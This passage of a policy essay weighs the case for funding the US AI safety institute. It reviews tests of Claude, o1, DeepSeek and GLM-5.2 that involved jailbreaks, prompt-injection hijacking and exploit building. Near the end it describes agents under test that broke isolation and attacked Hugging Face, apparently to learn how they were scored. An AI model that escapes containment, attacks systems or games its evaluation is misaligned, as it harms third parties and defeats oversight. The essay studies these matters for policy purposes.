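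They also complained that the Bommasani article didn't disclose company ties held by five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a bill to establish the institute, so some supporters of testing have commercial interests as well.

The most useful idea in Casper and colleagues' paper is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report the results. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. When evidence is poor, there can be good reason to postpone a ban, but there is also reason to require labels, because they provide information.

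"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen ways governments could gather evidence about AI, starting with a public institute to research risks and evaluate systems. In its February 2025 comparison, the institute was the only one of the fifteen that the United States had fully put in place.

The institute demands even less of companies than process regulation does, because they take part voluntarily. A small testing office is also hard to describe as "highly committal". Bommasani and his co-authors themselves called for evaluations, red-teaming and incident reporting, so although the two groups disagree a good deal about regulation, they disagree very little about testing.

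In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California bill to regulate advanced AI, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Two years later, she said she would have supported $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop. These positions are consistent if imposing duties on companies requires stronger evidence than funding research does.

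Voluntary testing makes the institute easy to justify, but it also makes the results less reliable. If a company can refuse a test or choose which models to submit, the institute's evidence may have the same bias as the company's own disclosures.

### The charge of circularity

A related objection is that the case for the institute is circular. Supporters say the government needs the institute to find out how dangerous AI is, but the government would already have to know this to justify the funding.

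Doctors routinely order tests under similar conditions. A patient can get a scan without first proving that she has cancer, but she should have a symptom or risk factor. The scan must also be able to come back clear, because a scan that always found cancer would give the doctor no information.

The institute met the first condition in 2023, when AI was improving quickly, its developers were warning about it, and there were few good tests. The second condition is more of a problem, because the Department of Commerce announced in 2024 that the institute would test advanced models "to assess potential and emerging risks" but didn't specify what results would be reassuring enough to justify a smaller institute. The number of benchmarks in NIST's budget request couldn't show this either.

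The charge of circularity is therefore a weak objection to starting the institute, but it becomes stronger the longer the institute runs without a way to judge its value. By 2026 the institute had published some evidence, so its supporters could no longer rely only on the promise of it.

### What the tests of Claude and o1 measured

In 2024 the institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before release. The first detailed results came from a test that the institute and its British counterpart ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their findings four weeks later.

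NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. In the hacking tests, the model had to find a secret piece of text hidden in a computer system. The testers gave it software tools and ran it in a loop:

1. They sent the model a description of the task and a record of everything it had done so far.
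2. The model proposed a command.
3. The testers' software ran the command in a sealed virtual environment and added the result to the record.
4. The loop repeated until the model found the text or ran out of steps.

The testers counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually try again. It also raises the scores. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

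In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, without the part on safeguards. The main hacking results were as follows:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public challenges (American test) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Tasks for a technical non-expert (British test) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice (British test) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

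The differences between the models amount to only a few tasks. On the public challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. Claude's lead of seven percentage points on the 14 apprentice tasks was also a difference of one task. o1's largest lead was four challenges out of 40. With so few challenges, each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so even this lead is only suggestive.

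The American institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Claude scored well below human experts on three types of question, about the same on questions about tables, and slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The British institute didn't publish its biology results.

The safeguard results were more worrying. Using publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the American institute got Claude to answer most of the requests it should have refused. But a broken safeguard is dangerous only if the model can provide dangerous information, and the biology questions didn't test knowledge of weapons.

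*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the results raised "alarming questions". The results are a fair reason to distrust the safeguards, but they don't show that Claude could help anyone make a weapon.

The testers, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), were more cautious, and warned readers of the Claude report not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release. They said that judging the size and probability of a risk requires information they hadn't collected. For biology, they thought studies of people doing real laboratory work would be a better guide, and Hong and colleagues later ran such a study.

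The two institutes also had little time and spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to hire a person for the same tasks. Real users with more time and money could probably get better results. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added that the early version they tested had trouble using tools and lacked some of the final safeguards.

### From safety tests to comparisons with China

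After the institute became CAISI, its main published evaluations compared Chinese models with American ones. Evaluating advanced Chinese models was one of its tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan. In September 2025 it published the results of testing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to be hijacked by instructions that an attacker had hidden in material the agent read, such as an email. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords, but only in a simulation,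 so nobody suffered any loss.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a narrower conclusion, that these DeepSeek models were easier to misuse. A year earlier, public jailbreaks had usually worked on Claude, an American model. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but the change suggests that the strength of a model's safeguards depends more on its developer's effort than on the developer's country.

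NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is a better argument for public testing. The model was about two months behind the best American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Some of CAISI's benchmarks were private, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, and CAISI had committed to the full set before seeing the results.

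CAISI combined the results using a method that psychologists use to score exams. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and put them on a scale where 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten.

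DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model (10<sup>460/400</sup>). On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. But the scale doesn't show the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is closer to a test of danger. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. In one test, models built attacks on known flaws in a part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the possible goals, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten attack-development tasks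 with no stated malicious purpose.

The biology results are harder to interpret because CAISI didn't check whether the models' answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. A model that confidently gives an attacker wrong instructions would do badly on this test, although it might be less dangerous than one that gives a few correct ones.

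| Model and year | Main result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges; jailbreaks usually worked | Capability and weak safeguards |
| o1, 2024 | Solved 18 of the same 40 challenges | Capability |
| Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | Easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models | Weak safeguards and relative performance |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release | Relative performance |
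| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Relative performance |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | Developed parts of attacks on real software without refusing | Capability and relative performance |

None of these results shows that a model has harmed anyone. The capability results do make the anticipated harm more plausible, and they are better evidence than Biden's 2023 order offered. The comparisons with China are mostly relevant to a separate question, whether the US or China is ahead.

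### Whether anyone acts on the results

A test reduces danger only if someone acts differently because of the result. This dependence is probably the weakest part of the case for the institute.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) pointed out that no official or company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the government's decision. Transformer also found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their latest models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

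The companies may have fixed problems that CAISI reported privately. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that it could measure what the models were capable of. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. But it doesn't give an example, and NIST's summary of the Claude test doesn't mention any change Anthropic made before release.

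In June 2026 the White House made this harder to judge. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The GLM-5.2 report is dated a few weeks later, so the halt was either temporary or incomplete.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. CAISI has looked for ways to reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods of evaluating AI that keep data confidential. But if nobody outside the government can see what CAISI found or what happened next, supporters can't use those findings to show that testing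 works.

### A break-even calculation

The last premise is that testing costs little compared with the harm. The example below uses invented numbers for risk and damage.

Suppose that an AI-assisted disaster would cause $10 billion in damage. The institute breaks even if the damage it prevents in an average year equals its yearly budget. With $10 million a year, it would have to lower the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, or prevent one such disaster every 1,000 years on average. With $47.7 million, the increase that NIST requested for AI in fiscal 2025, it would have to lower the chance by about 0.48 points, or prevent one disaster about every 210 years.

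The required reduction depends heavily on the size of the disaster:

| Yearly cost | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $47.7 million | 4.77 points | 0.48 points | 0.048 points |
| $100 million | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The institute can reduce the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points only if the risk is at least that large. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster is only 0.05 percent, eliminating it would prevent an expected loss of $5 million a year, which would not justify spending $10 million a year on this basis.

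A real institute would also be far from perfect. To prevent the disaster, it has to test the right model, find something that others would have missed, and persuade someone to act. The following assumptions would produce a reduction of exactly 0.1 points:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the disaster without the institute | 2% |
| Chance that the institute tests the model responsible | 50% |
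| Chance that it finds a danger nobody else would have found | 20% |
| Chance that someone then acts and prevents the disaster | 50% |

If the last figure is 10 percent instead of 50, the reduction falls to 0.02 points, and the government gets $2 million of expected benefit for its $10 million. Giving officials a reason to act on the results could therefore be worth more than paying for extra tests.

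Nobody can measure the total reduction in risk directly, because a disaster probably won't happen in any given year, with or without the institute. To detect a fall in annual risk from 2 percent to 1.9 percent with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need to observe around 300,000 years with the institute and another 300,000 without it.

Researchers could still measure some of the steps. They could count how often CAISI finds problems that the developer missed, and how often the developer fixes them. They could also measure uplift, the help that AI gives people beyond what they could do without it. On 24 November 2026, when the institute was three years old, NIST asked for public comments on a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The late date means that Commerce was right that the science was immature, but also that supporters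 had been asking for money without a settled way to measure the main risk.

A sceptic might also object that this arithmetic can justify almost anything. Someone who assumes a $10 trillion catastrophe can defend the institute by claiming that it reduces the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, which is too small for anyone to check. It is therefore better to argue from losses that people can estimate reasonably well, and to ask what else the money could achieve.

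### What the money could do instead

The institute's budget comes out of NIST's research funds, so NIST can't spend the same money on harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud and discrimination. Suppose $10 million spent on tools against voice-cloning fraud would reliably prevent $30 million in losses. To do as well with the same money, an institute guarding against a $10 billion disaster would need to reduce the disaster's probability by 0.3 percentage points, three times the reduction needed to break even.

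Skilled staff are probably scarcer than money. An engineer testing whether a model can break into a network is not available to test whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. The 2024 test of Claude had no section on fraud or discrimination.

Supporters can reply that much of the work is useful against both ordinary harms and possible disasters. In the DeepSeek test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. These are ordinary crimes, and a company choosing an AI assistant would benefit from the results even if no disaster ever happened. This reply works well for security tests but not for tests of discrimination.

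Moving the money to documented harms wouldn't end the argument about evidence either. Biden's order had treated discrimination as its best-established harm. Yet according to Casper and colleagues, Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University center, dismissed proposals to deal with AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

The budget also excludes costs to companies and their customers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could delay new models and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times. That concern is reasonable for compulsory approval but much less so for CAISI's tests, because a company can release its model regardless of the results.

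### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had been taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

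OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. At a House hearing the next day, Representative Jay Obernolte called this a "loss of control" and told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that it "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". Obernolte asked whether CAISI had enough resources, and again said it needed about $100 million a year.

Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted talented people to join the government for "tours of duty". His answer, as FedScoop reports it, didn't mention the attack, but he called testing and evaluation important work. In January, according to MeriTalk, he had wanted CAISI to focus on standards instead.

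The attack strengthens the case that officials made in 2023 by showing that the kind of harm they warned about is possible. Biden's order described models that could carry out cyberattacks or evade human control, and critics could fairly call both dangers hypothetical at the time. By the end of July 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company without anyone telling them to.

The attack doesn't show that the evidence in 2023 was good. A forecast can come true even if the reasons for it were weak, and the order named so many possible harms that some were likely to happen. The attack also provides little evidence about biological weapons or how likely a much larger disaster is.

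The attack also doesn't show that a bigger institute would have prevented it. The institute had existed for more than two and a half years and had an agreement with OpenAI, but the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, which the institute doesn't supervise. An institute test might have shown that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI already suspected that, since it was testing the model's hacking ability.

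The attack also had no malicious human behind it, so an office that tested only whether AI would help terrorists or hostile governments could easily have missed the danger.

Advocates of more testing also have to accept that a test caused the attack. The fourth premise should therefore include the risk that tests themselves do damage, especially when evaluators remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. NIST could address this risk by working out how to contain AI models during tests and publishing the method for companies to use. The case for this work doesn't depend on any forecast of catastrophe.
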